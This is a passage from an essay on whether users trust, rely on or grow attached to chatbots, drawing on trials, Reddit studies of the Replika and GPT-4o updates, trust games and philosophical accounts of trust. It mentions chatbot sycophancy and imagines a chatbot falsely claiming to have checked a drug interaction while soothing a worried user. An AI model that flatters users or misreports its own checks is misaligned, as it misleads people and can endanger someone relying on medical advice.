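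Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour so that they did not rely only on self-reports. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time a goodbye took. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 66 points, compared with 36 among those who finished immediately.

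Some of those goodbyes may have been politeness, since many people say "please" and "thank you" to machines. But the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that something beyond politeness developed with repeated use, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Goodbyes also tracked how relationship-seeking the chatbot was less closely than the ratings did. They were most common with the moderately relationship-seeking version, but the coldest version also received many, so the relationship-seeking versions did not clearly receive more overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

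People may not recognise or admit how they use chatbots, so it is worth measuring their behaviour. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research in which conversation logs showed 92.9% of participants treating a chatbot as a companion at least once, but only 11.8% said they used one for companionship.

### Attachment without a higher opinion of the chatbot's help

Participants were sadder to lose the warm, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot than the cold ones, but this attachment was probably not a by-product of cognitive trust, that is, of believing that the warm versions did their job better. Participants judged the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful, and the trial was large enough to rule out an advantage in helpfulness of much more than 2 points for the warm versions.

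The attachment in this trial therefore fits the idea of an affective commitment. The persuasion experiments gave little evidence that users had such a commitment or that it did much to change their minds. Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence that it exists, because they randomly assigned the chatbot's manner and tracked how people's feelings changed over weeks.

However, helpfulness isn't the same as trustworthiness, since someone could find two chatbots equally helpful and still think one more honest. Kirk and colleagues report no measure of trust. Their measure of reliance is broader than the philosophers' concept because it combines having used the chatbot's information or advice with wanting to talk to it about problems between sessions. A person can want to discuss a problem without planning to act on the chatbot's advice.

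People who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, but rated it 4.3 points less helpful. Both gaps widened over the following weeks. Policy debates give people little advice to act on, which explains part of the gap in reliance. It is harder to see why people would turn more to a chatbot whose help they value less, unless they were getting something else from it, such as the relief of putting a worry into words.

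In theories of human relationships, trust usually comes before attachment, but *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* argues that the order may be reversed with conversational AI. On this view, friendly exchanges create a bond before the user considers whether the system is reliable, and the bond then makes her more willing to accept its recommendations. If that had happened in the trial, helpfulness ratings would probably have risen as people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. The ratings did not rise, but four weeks may be too short to show the effect, and helpfulness ratings are only a rough measure of cognitive trust.

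People can want more of something without trusting it, as smokers do with cigarettes. Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. In 23% of participants, separation distress grew over the month while enjoyment of the chatbot fell. This pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking versions, by about one extra person in every 23. Some apparent devotion to a chatbot could therefore be closer to craving.

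The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. Sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised trust more reliably than a friendly tone did, so some of the attachment may have been a response to agreement. An affectionate chatbot that would also contradict people might have produced less attachment.

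### Heavy users and users who formed no bond

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had run a trial of similar length, which Cathy Fang and colleagues described in 2025. According to Lakhan, they assigned 981 people different ways of talking with a chatbot and different topics for four weeks. The assignments had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised. How much participants chose to use the chatbot was a better predictor, and heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

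Heavy use may have caused these problems, but lonely people may also have chosen to chat more. Fang and colleagues let participants choose how much to use the chatbot, so their trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. Likewise, if the daughter sees less of her friends than she did a year ago, the chatbot may have taken their place, or she may have turned to it because caring for her father left her with no other company.

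The trial by Kirk and colleagues also found that relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Participants felt slightly better just after talking with a relationship-seeking version than with a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. A little comfort after each conversation is consistent with a safe haven. A secure base should also help people get on with the rest of their lives, and the trial found no evidence of that, though general health questionnaires might miss a small gain in confidence.

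*Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) reports a 2024 study in which 27 young Swedes and Norwegians used My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, for four weeks. They answered open questions after one week, halfway through and at the end. None described a strong social bond with the chatbot, although many were polite to it and several followed its suggestions when little was at stake, including a man who was delighted with its carbonara recipe.

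The study was small, and its participants came from the researchers' own networks and had little previous experience with My AI, so it cannot be used to estimate how common attachment is. It does show that people can rely on a chatbot in everyday life without being attached to it. The participants cooked from My AI's recipes and used its ideas, but many would not rely on it for scientific facts or anything else they needed to verify.

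The My AI users were also reluctant to share personal information, unlike the participants in Kirk's steering trial. Those participants rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at an average of 68 out of 100, far above the other attachment measures, and the rating was high even for the cold versions of the chatbot. The difference may have little to do with either chatbot. Nearly all the My AI users were unsure what Snapchat did with their data, whereas Kirk's participants were writing to researchers who had explained the study and obtained their consent. People also confide in strangers on trains, and whether they confide can depend less on a bond than on what they think might happen to the information.

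### Whether these bonds count as attachment

Bowlby's definition of attachment includes more than separation distress and a wish for contact, and researchers disagree about whether a bond with a chatbot must meet the full definition to count as attachment. *Human-AI attachment* describes one group of researchers who say it must, which requires the chatbot to serve as both a safe haven and a secure base.

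Dedicated companion chatbots provide the best evidence of emotional attachment. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Distress at separation is also well documented. For example, some Replika users grieved when an update changed their companion. The secure base is the marker of attachment with the least support. Lakhan, who accepts that people form meaningful bonds with AI, calls the evidence for it tentative.

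*Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems* (2026) is more sceptical. It replies to McDaniel and colleagues, who had argued that people's dealings with digital assistants and chatbots increasingly resemble attachment, and offers other explanations, including ones based on learning. A learning explanation might be that the daughter opens the chatbot when she is worried, feels relieved by its answer, and so becomes more likely to open it next time. From outside, this looks like someone returning to a safe haven, but it could be a habit. One could test this by offering her a different chatbot that relieved her worry just as well. She should switch fairly easily if it is a habit, but miss the old one if she is attached to it.

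Many studies cannot settle how emotional attachment differs from trust because they measured something else. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, covers eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Only three measured it as an emotional relationship, while the other five used ideas from addiction research, so a high score in those five could reflect compulsion rather than a bond. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) notes that trust, reliance, attachment and dependence are labels for different processes. Of 22 empirical studies in that review, Yan gave 16 relatively little weight and the other six moderate weight.

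The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids some of these weaknesses, but it measured attachment mainly through sadness at parting, a sense of being understood, and the wish for more contact. These are closer to missing someone than to feeling safe with them. The aspects of attachment that most resemble trust have the least evidence, at least for general-purpose chatbots.

### A scale for affective trust

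Psychologists have also tried to measure the emotional side of trust directly. For *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024) collected 33 pairs of opposite adjectives from older research on trust. They asked people to use the pairs to rate human and AI agents in short written scenarios, then analysed the answers of 151 participants to see which ratings rose and fell together. Eighteen pairs, such as "unreliable – reliable" and "incompetent – competent", formed a group that the researchers called cognitive trust. They called a second group of nine pairs, including "apathetic – empathetic" and "ignoring – caring", affective trust.

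Both scores predicted how much people said they trusted the agent overall, but the cognitive score predicted it much more strongly. The question's wording may have contributed to this, because it asked about trusting the assistant to provide "guidance and service". In a later experiment, Shang and colleagues had ChatGPT write conversations designed to inspire more or less of each kind of trust, and analysed ratings from 168 readers. An emotionally sensitive manner raised overall trust considerably when the assistant seemed less competent, but added little when it seemed competent. This is concerning because an assistant's manner should not reassure people when its advice is weak.

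Agents that scored high on the affective scale usually scored high on the cognitive one too, with a correlation of 0.78. In a small preliminary study, 44 people compared two chatbots' replies to someone who felt lonely. The more empathetic chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale and 0.80 points higher on the cognitive one. In the steering trial, by contrast, warmth did not improve ratings of helpfulness. Perhaps a few kind sentences make a chatbot seem competent, but the impression fades once people use it themselves. The task may also matter, since empathy is part of replying well to a lonely person.

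To make the scores more distinct, Shang and colleagues dropped six pairs that did not belong clearly enough to one group, including "malicious – benevolent", "harmful – well-intentioned" and "insincere – sincere". This was reasonable for a scale meant to separate two things, but those three pairs were the most directly about goodwill. Of the nine affective pairs that remain, "self-serving – altruistic" comes closest to describing motives. Most of the others describe a manner, and a customer could rate a charming salesman highly on them while knowing that he was after her money.

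The missing pairs may also point to a problem with dividing trust into thinking and feeling, because the optimism in Jones's early account covers both goodwill and competence. If people judge someone's intentions partly by his warmth and partly by how well he does his work, questions about good intentions will not fit neatly on either scale.

### What users think a chatbot intends

In Jones's account, trust requires optimism about the other party's intentions, so warmth alone is not enough. The measures of attachment do not assess this optimism. A participant can be sad that the conversations are over and comfortable sharing personal thoughts without having any view about whether the chatbot wished her well.

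Feeling understood comes closer to believing that the chatbot means well. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot was aware of what they were thinking or feeling, and whether it really understood them. But an interrogator can understand a suspect without wishing him well. The friend-or-tool rating comes closer still, since friends are supposed to care about each other. However, it doesn't show whether participants who moved towards "friend" thought the chatbot cared about them or only found it chatty and pleasant.

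The trial also changed what people thought about AI minds. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, participants rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seemed, and about 5 points higher on whether they actually were conscious or had feelings, although most still believed that they were not. Impressions may therefore change more than beliefs do. A chatbot may need a mind to have goodwill, so these changes could be a step towards optimism about its intentions. But people could also think that a chatbot has feelings and is indifferent or hostile to them.

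Some users describe a chatbot's motives with suspicion. One of the Snapchat users wrote that My AI was "pretending to be your friend but trying to figure you out", and complained that advertisements made it obvious the aim was to earn money. Another thought its friendliness was meant to flatter the user. Both took the chatbot's warmth as a reason to distrust it. Others, who thought of My AI as a social chatbot and not a search tool, were more forgiving of its mistakes. They may have given it the benefit of the doubt, as people do with someone who means well, or they may have expected less accuracy from something made for chatting.

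Committed users of companion chatbots seem less suspicious, but they may not expect care from the chatbot either. Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users for *Beyond Human Bonds*, and these users found their companions supportive and non-judgemental. They opened up gradually, as people do with a new friend, and benefited emotionally without expecting a mutual exchange. A user can feel soothed by a companion that never judges her either because she believes it is kind or because she believes nobody is there to judge.

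Researchers could learn more by showing users a chatbot action that has both a kind and an unkind explanation. Suppose the daughter's chatbot asked how much her father had in savings. If she trusted its intentions, she would probably assume the question was meant to help with the cost of his care. If not, she may suspect that somebody wants the information. Comparing such reactions with attachment scores would show whether the users who would miss a chatbot most are also the ones who think it means well. The two groups might differ, since the daughter could dread losing her chatbot and still refuse to answer its question.

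## Betrayal and disappointment when a chatbot fails or changes

Users' reactions to a chatbot's failures can also show what they thought it intended. If the daughter treated hers as a reference book, learning that an answer was wrong should disappoint her. If she thought it was looking out for her father, she may feel betrayed. Under the betrayal test, a person trusted someone if being let down calls for a sense of betrayal, and only relied on them if it calls for disappointment.

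### Feeling betrayed and being betrayed

Saying that a breach of trust "calls for" a feeling of betrayal can mean either that the person would feel betrayed or that the feeling would be fitting. Philosophers often combine the two. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, describes a common view on which trusting someone includes a disposition to feel betrayed, and justifiably so, if they break that trust. But a user could feel betrayed by a chatbot without justification, in which case the breach calls for betrayal only in the first sense.

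A user's feeling of betrayal is evidence of her earlier attitude toward the chatbot. Someone who is indignant at a restaurant bill presumably expected a smaller one, and someone who feels betrayed presumably expected loyalty or care. Whether the feeling is fitting depends on what the chatbot is like. Kelsall imagines a man who accuses his broken-down car of betraying him, and finds this absurd because a car can't wrong anyone, although a salesman who lied about it could. The man is mistaken about his car, but he may still feel betrayed.

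Even if chatbots cannot betray anyone, people may still be mistaken to trust them. Being right to feel betrayed also does not show that the trust was deserved, since a swindler's victim is right to feel betrayed.

Kelsall's discussion suggests that feeling betrayed is fitting only if the other party had accepted the truster's dependence, at least implicitly. Kant's neighbours told the time by his walks, but he didn't know this, so they would be wrong to complain of betrayal if he walked late. The breach must also show disregard. Kelsall quotes the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who says betrayal lies in "the indifference to the victim" and not in an intention to harm. Actual harm isn't necessary either. In one of Kelsall's examples, Joanne betrays Sally by telling Sally's secret to a woman who dies before she can spread it, even though Sally loses nothing.

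Chatbots often seem to accept a user's dependence. Kelsall explains that, on Hawley's account, people take on commitments by inviting others to depend on them, and even answering a question about whether there is beer in the fridge implies a commitment to answer truthfully. Chatbots constantly answer questions and may also tell users to come back whenever they like. This gives people more excuse for feeling betrayed by a chatbot than by a car, even if the chatbot has made no real commitment. It is harder to say that a chatbot disregards its users, because if it cannot care about anyone, its indifference is not an attitude toward them.

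### Grief and anger after an update

Much of the evidence on how users react comes from updates that changed a chatbot's personality. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two such updates. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companions after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update.

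Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT one. Posts that expressed sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts about such a loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that Reddit users are not typical. The unhappiest of them may also have posted most after an update, so the figures can't show what proportion of all users grieved.

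Grief shows that people valued what they lost, but not that they trusted it, since people also grieve for a house that has burned down. The separation distress that Kirk and colleagues measured doesn't show trust either.

The protests over GPT-4o are more informative because users gave their reasons. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, restored it within days after complaints, and retired it permanently in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during the first nine days of the protests. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% said they depended on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." Others complained that GPT-5 was less creative. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people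 who write for a public campaign may exaggerate what they feel.

Some of these users also wrote about trust. One said that GPT-4o meant "continuity, trust, and healing" for thousands of people. Another told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that removing it felt cruel and was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". The second user was referring to trust in OpenAI, and Lai found that users felt betrayed by the people responsible for the model's "death".

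Anger at the company seems partly separate from grief. Lai found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts that mentioned a lost choice were not reliably more likely to use the language of friendship, grief or betrayal. A user can resent OpenAI for taking GPT-4o away without having loved or trusted the model.

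A later study, Wu's (2026) *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, does not clearly separate trust in the model from emotional attachment or reliance. Wu used a small OpenAI model to sort 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% fell into a category called "trust and relational continuity". But this category also covers emotional support, a sense of safety and the loss of a relationship, so it could include users who only missed being comforted. Another reason, given in 28% of these posts, was that no other model was an adequate substitute, which a person who merely relied on GPT-4o could also say.

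OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, but according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, some people with AI companions still mourned GPT-4o. This looks like attachment to a particular chatbot, which doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it.

### Whom users blame

If people trust their companions, some of them might feel betrayed when a companion's replies turn cold. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 posts, most of them from five Reddit forums, on how relationships with AI companions end or change. Many users distinguished the companion from the company's software and saw the companion as a victim. "I am literally watching as they tear my companion apart," one wrote. Some even distinguished their companion from the underlying language model, and interpreted unwelcome replies as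 the model interrupting.

Other users described the chatbot as breaking up with them. Some thought the company had forced the breakup, while others blamed the chatbot itself. Those who blamed the chatbot come closest to feeling betrayed by it, although ending a relationship isn't necessarily a betrayal. Poonsiriwong and colleagues aimed to identify kinds of reaction, not count them, so their work can't show how common this one is.

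A user who blames the company may be showing trust in the companion. On Jones's early account, someone who trusts looks for innocent explanations, as a user does when she insists that her companion would never speak to her so coldly unless somebody had tampered with it. But after an update somebody has changed the software, so she may be right.

For the same reason, an update is a poor case for the betrayal test. A company altered the companion, so the companion itself has not broken faith with anyone. If a brain injury makes a kind man cold towards his wife, she may grieve for the man he was without feeling that he has betrayed her. The absence of that feeling would hardly show that she never trusted him. Chatbot users often try to recover what they had. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who, after an update, write new instructions for their companion or move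 it to another company's service. People don't usually do this much for someone they think has betrayed them.

Researchers who read posts closely can often tell whom a writer blames, and so can separate anger at the company from grief for the companion. Betrayal is harder to separate from disappointment. De Freitas and his colleagues classified emotions such as anger and sadness, but an angry post might come from a customer who has lost a good product or from someone who thinks a friend has betrayed them. Lai's list of phrases for detecting "relational" protest groups betrayal with grief and attachment.

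### Losing to a machine

Economic games allow a cleaner comparison because a person and a machine can cause the same loss. *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018), an early example with 387 participants, used the same kind of trust game as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. Investors could entrust any part of $10 to a partner, who received three times that amount. Some investors had a human partner, while others had a "robot", a program that picked its response at random from what human partners had returned after receiving the same amount. In some of the robot pairings, a person who made no decisions kept whatever the robot did not return.

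In an experiment by Schniter and colleagues, investors entrusted similar sums to people and robots (medians of $6.50 and $6), then rated their emotions. The researchers treat frustration as a response to any obstacle, and anger as a response to signs that a partner values one's welfare too little. Frustration increased as earnings fell, with no reliable difference between human and robot partners. Anger increased more steeply with losses when the partner was human. An investor whose loss was one standard deviation larger reported 0.60 standard deviations more anger if the partner was human, 0.28 if it was a robot playing alone, and 0.42 if another person received the robot's winnings.

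People therefore risked as much money on a robot as on a human but took the loss less personally. This is roughly what one would expect if they relied on both partners but trusted only the human. However, anger also increased with losses to a robot, and betrayal was not among the six emotions analyzed. The investors also knew that the robot chose at random from other people's decisions. A chatbot composes its own replies, so users may find it easier to hold it responsible.

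People may also avoid taking a risk because they dread being betrayed. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, published in *Management Science*, tested this "betrayal aversion" in an experimental financial market. Participants could take advice from a human or an algorithmic adviser, with the same risk of betrayal from each. Betrayal aversion made them less willing to delegate to the human, which reduced their later earnings by 20%, but they showed no such aversion with the algorithm. Perhaps they didn't see losing money through an algorithm as betrayal.

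Language models seem to provoke stronger moral reactions than simpler programs do. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each participant played 50 rounds against a supposed human, 50 against a supposed rule-based program and 50 against a language model, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves for all three.

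Afterwards, 25 of the 30 participants said they condemned the language model more than the rule-based program for betraying them. One said of the rule-based program, "I don't feel anything; it's just the fixed choices of code." Another was "very angry" that the language model had defected in the final round when the participant had not. The same system controlled both opponents, so the difference must have come largely from what participants believed about their opponent.

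These reactions come closer to betrayal by a chatbot than anything in the trust game, but they are hard to interpret. The question assumed that a betrayal had happened, and participants could choose only between the two machines, so they could not say that they condemned neither or that they condemned the human more. Some of the condemnation came from high expectations of a very capable system, which sounds more like disappointment.

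The language model in this game was also a rival instructed to maximise its own score, whereas the daughter's chatbot had offered to help her. People may not trust a rival to begin with. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that participants in five economic games expected ChatGPT to be more self-serving than a person, and cooperated less when they knew it was making the decisions. Someone who expects selfishness has little trust to lose. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) describes nine earlier experiments in which people also cooperated less with AI than with other people. But according to The Next Web (2021), these participants had expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, and they reported little guilt about letting it down. They may have counted on the AI without thinking they owed it anything.

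### Betrayal by objects and trust without betrayal

People can feel betrayed by things that they know have no goodwill. In *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, Boyd (2024) gives the example of an alarm clock that fails to go off and makes its owner miss a flight. Boyd thinks the owner might well feel betrayed by the clock, even though he never thought it wished him well. A climber might feel the same about a rope that snaps, and an old man about his own memory. Boyd explains such reactions with Nguyen's idea of an unquestioning attitude. The owner had stopped asking whether the clock would work.

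Kelsall and Boyd can agree that people sometimes feel betrayed by objects. They may disagree about whether the feeling is ever fitting, since Kelsall denies that it is for cars and Boyd leaves the question open for clocks. If people sometimes feel betrayed by clocks, a user who feels betrayed by a chatbot need not have thought that it cared about her, so on Baier's account she may never have trusted it.

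Boyd doubts that people can take an unquestioning attitude to chatbots as they do to clocks. He thinks people feel betrayed by a machine when it surprises them by not doing what they set it to do, whereas a chatbot's answers are supposed to be new to the user. But people can take for granted that an answer will be true without being able to predict what it will say, as the daughter could when she asked the chatbot about a missed dose.

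The betrayal test also misses some cases of trust. Updike's boy went on trusting the father who had failed to catch him. A patient who trusts her surgeon completely may feel sad but not betrayed when an operation fails despite the surgeon's best efforts. If betrayal requires disregard, an honest mistake doesn't warrant feeling betrayed, however much trust there was. The milder feeling of being let down may suit such cases better, but people also say that products let them down.

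A useful test would therefore need a failure that would show disregard if a person did it, such as lying to someone to avoid trouble. It would also need to ask users what they thought the chatbot had done wrong, because they might say they felt "betrayed" either because they could no longer rely on it without checking or because they believed it had stopped caring.

### The day the error comes to light

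Suppose the chatbot told the daughter that her father could take a certain painkiller with his blood pressure tablets, and the pharmacist now says he shouldn't. She may first be angry with herself for putting the leaflets away. She may also be angry with the company for selling a product that gives medical advice so confidently. Neither reaction reveals much about her attitude to the chatbot.

A user who is only disappointed when a chatbot gives her a wrong answer about drug interactions may still have trusted it. If a kind pharmacist she had known for years had given her the same answer because he misremembered a list, she would probably have forgiven him, and nobody would conclude that she had only relied on him. If she thinks the chatbot made a similar honest mistake, she has no reason to feel betrayed by it either.

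If she does feel betrayed, her explanation matters more than the feeling. She might say, "It had always been right before." That would fit the unquestioning attitude Boyd's traveller had towards his clock. Or she might say, "It knew how frightened I was for him." Then she had been counting on its concern, which Baier and Jones would call trust. If chatbots have no concern for anyone, her sense of betrayal is unfitting, and her trust would have been just as misplaced if every answer had been correct.

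Her reaction would reveal more if she instead reread the conversation and found that the chatbot had claimed to check the painkiller against her father's prescriptions, which she had never given it. She had written that she was too tired to go to the pharmacy, and it had told her not to worry. A person who did this would have put her comfort, or their own convenience, ahead of her father's safety. If she reacts as she would to a faulty thermometer, she probably only relied on the chatbot. If she is hurt that it told her not to worry, she had probably taken those words as a sign that it cared.

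## Accounts on which people can trust things that are not agents

If people can trust only agents, someone who reacts to a chatbot's mistake as she would to a faulty thermometer was only relying on the chatbot. Defenders of non-agential accounts reply that people can trust thermometers too. They agree that trust is more than reliance, but they think the difference lies in how a person relies on something, not in what she thinks it feels or intends. If they are right, the daughter could have trusted her chatbot while knowing that it was not an agent.

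### Relying without questioning

Rock climbers talk about trusting their ropes, and in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen takes them literally. A novice puts her weight on the rope gradually and keeps telling herself that it will hold. She may have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use, and halfway up the wall she is relying on hers to save her life, but she does not yet trust it. Some climbers learn to trust the rope by deliberately jumping off again and again until falling bores them. They then stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb.

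Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Trusting a source on some subject means not questioning the information it provides on that subject. The attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that X will do P with a second disposition to deflect questions about the first. Nguyen takes this structure from Holton's account of resolutions. A man who resolves to run every morning intends both to run and not to let rain or a warm bed change his mind.

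The second disposition distinguishes trust from merely not thinking about something. Nguyen trusts the pavement, and one uneven slab does not make him start testing each step. He distrusts icy ground and examines it as he walks. He neither trusts nor distrusts an ordinary hiking path. He may walk for a while without thinking about his feet, but he looks down as soon as the path gets bumpy. He calls this neutral state "non-trust", a term he takes from Hawley.

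Someone can question a thing at length before trusting it, as the climber does, and still have some general doubts afterwards. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how fallible memory is and admits that her own is fallible too, but who never doubts her memory of what she had for breakfast. Likewise, a chatbot user may agree that chatbots make things up but never wonder whether the answer she is reading is made up. A survey question about how reliable chatbots are would not detect this kind of trust.

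Nguyen's own experience suggests that the attitude is distinct from both reliance and a belief about goodwill. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could not stop being suspicious of them. He had lost something else, which is a good reason to think that there is such a state of mind, though a follower of Baier could still refuse to call it trust.

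Nguyen justifies calling this attitude trust by appealing to betrayal. People feel betrayed by their own failing memory or shaking hands, which never had goodwill or made promises, because they had counted on them as working parts of themselves. In Nguyen's view, people bring outside things into their thinking and acting in much the same way. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it, as if remembering it. When something this closely integrated fails, the person feels a kind of alienation that Nguyen counts as betrayal or something close to it. He does not claim that anyone can morally blame a rope.

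This explanation does not quite match Nguyen's definition. He says that he would feel annoyed but not betrayed if a shelf collapsed under his books, because the shelf is not part of how he acts. But few people ever question their shelves, and many would ignore a small creak, so by his definition they trust their shelves. Either the definition should also require that the thing be closely integrated into how a person acts, or people can trust something and not feel betrayed when it fails.

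Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others. A person may stop questioning a friend because she believes in his goodwill, and then she trusts him both in the sense that involves goodwill and in the unquestioning sense. Nguyen suggests that all forms of trust extend what a person can do, either by winning someone's cooperation or by making something a direct part of her own activity.

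### Giving discretion and not looking further

Nickel proposed another account in 2022, with medical AI in mind. On the definition that Viehoff quotes, someone trusts when she "is disposed to give a second entity discretion over some matter of value" because she expects both that it will do its job and that it ought to, since that is what it is for. On this account, if a hospital lets a diagnostic tool decide which scans a doctor should see first, the staff literally trust the tool, though they blame its designers when it fails.

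Viehoff regards Nickel's account as the closest of the non-agential accounts to agent-centred ones, because it still includes moral expectations of agents, namely the designers. Unlike Nguyen's account, it allows a person to trust something while thinking hard about what she is doing. Suppose a patient spends a week deciding whether to let a program adjust her insulin, then lets it, but worries about it every night. On Nickel's account she trusts the program, while on Nguyen's she relies on it without trusting it, like the novice on the rope.

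Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019) describes a less demanding attitude, which it calls simple trust. As Viehoff quotes the paper, a person has simple trust in Y if she is willing to rely on Y for some purpose and plans to do so "without intentionally generating and/or processing further information about Y's capabilities". The definition includes neither resistance to doubt nor a view about what Y ought to do.

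Simple trust covers people who would deny that they trust anything. Suppose a hiker has to cross an old footbridge before dark and cannot test it. She plans to cross without finding out more, so she has simple trust in the bridge, even though she is terrified at every step. Nguyen's definition excludes her because she constantly questions whether the bridge will hold. It also excludes someone who is too lazy to check a thing but would check it at the first hint of trouble.

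While these definitions concern the person who trusts, Simion and Kelp describe what would make an AI system deserve trust, without requiring it to have a mind. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) explains that, on their view, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet the obligations that come from its function. That function may come from what its designers intended or from the reliable performance that keeps it useful. If a company designed a chatbot mainly to please its users, flattering answers would meet the obligations that come from its designers' intentions, but a user with a medical question would need it to meet those that come from reliable performance.

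### The argument from unpredictability

Manzini and colleagues defend talk of trust in AI differently, drawing on Ori Freiman's description of reliability as a law-like regularity that people can predict and measure. AI systems often lack such regularity, because they are complex and opaque and can take steps that nobody specified. Uncertainty is also essential to trust, since the more evidence people have about what someone will do, the less they need to trust that person. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the concept of trust can apply to people's dealings with AI, even though AI has no motives or commitments.

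The weather is a difficulty for this argument because farmers rely on rain that they cannot predict, yet Nguyen observes that when it fails they seem deeply disappointed but not betrayed. He suggests that they never try to make the weather part of their own activity, because it is so obviously independent of them. A simpler explanation is that farmers who study the sky and the forecast every day do not trust the weather by his definition, because they keep questioning it. Either way, relying on something uncertain is not enough to count as trusting it.

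Unpredictability does not rule out reliance either, since people can rely on something despite serious doubts. Manzini and colleagues themselves point out that uncertainty about people concerns their motives and commitments, while uncertainty about AI comes from the system and its surroundings. A defender of agent-centred accounts can say that only uncertainty about motives matters for trust.

The argument is stronger as a claim that trust requires uncertainty than as a claim that uncertainty is sufficient for trust. Manzini and colleagues also ask whether users expect an assistant to be competent and to share their interests. Even the claim that trust requires uncertainty needs care, because an experienced climber faces some risk but doesn't feel uncertain, and on Nguyen's account, people who trust something stop thinking about the uncertainty.

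### Checking without doubting, and habit without trust

Parents who watch their babysitter over a video link do not seem to trust her. Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, discusses this example and lists Nguyen among the philosophers who think that monitoring someone is incompatible with trusting them. In one of her own cases, someone trusts a very reliable relative with a task and then, by coincidence, cannot avoid seeing him do it. Their trust seems undamaged if they watch without suspicion. In another, Alice discovers that her partner Sam has had an affair and agrees to give the relationship a chance. Because Sam's promises now count for little, checking that the affair is over may help her trust him again.

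Both cases show that monitoring does not always harm trust, but they are consistent with the non-agential definitions. The person observing the relative does not question whether he will do the task, and she does not intentionally gather information about him. Alice does both, but she has not yet regained her trust in Sam. Her checking is like the novice climber's practice falls, which lead to trust but are not examples of it.

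A harder case is a hospital that requires a second nurse to check every dose. The second nurse may have complete confidence in her colleague and still examine each syringe because of the rule. She is intentionally gathering information about how well he works, so on Nguyen's account she has no simple trust in him, which seems wrong. Nguyen could reply that she checks without treating the matter as open, but he would then have to separate checking from questioning, which he usually mentions together. Similarly, a thorough person might read the leaflet every evening without doubting the chatbot's answer.

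Other critics worry that these accounts count too much as trust, including mere habit like that of Kant's neighbours. Donati objects that accounts which extend trust to AI risk an "overly broad definition of trust" that includes relationships with no moral side. She contrasts a shelf, which holds books or fails to, with a driverless car that may have to choose which pedestrian to endanger. For Donati, trust comes in degrees, and AI systems belong somewhere between people and objects.

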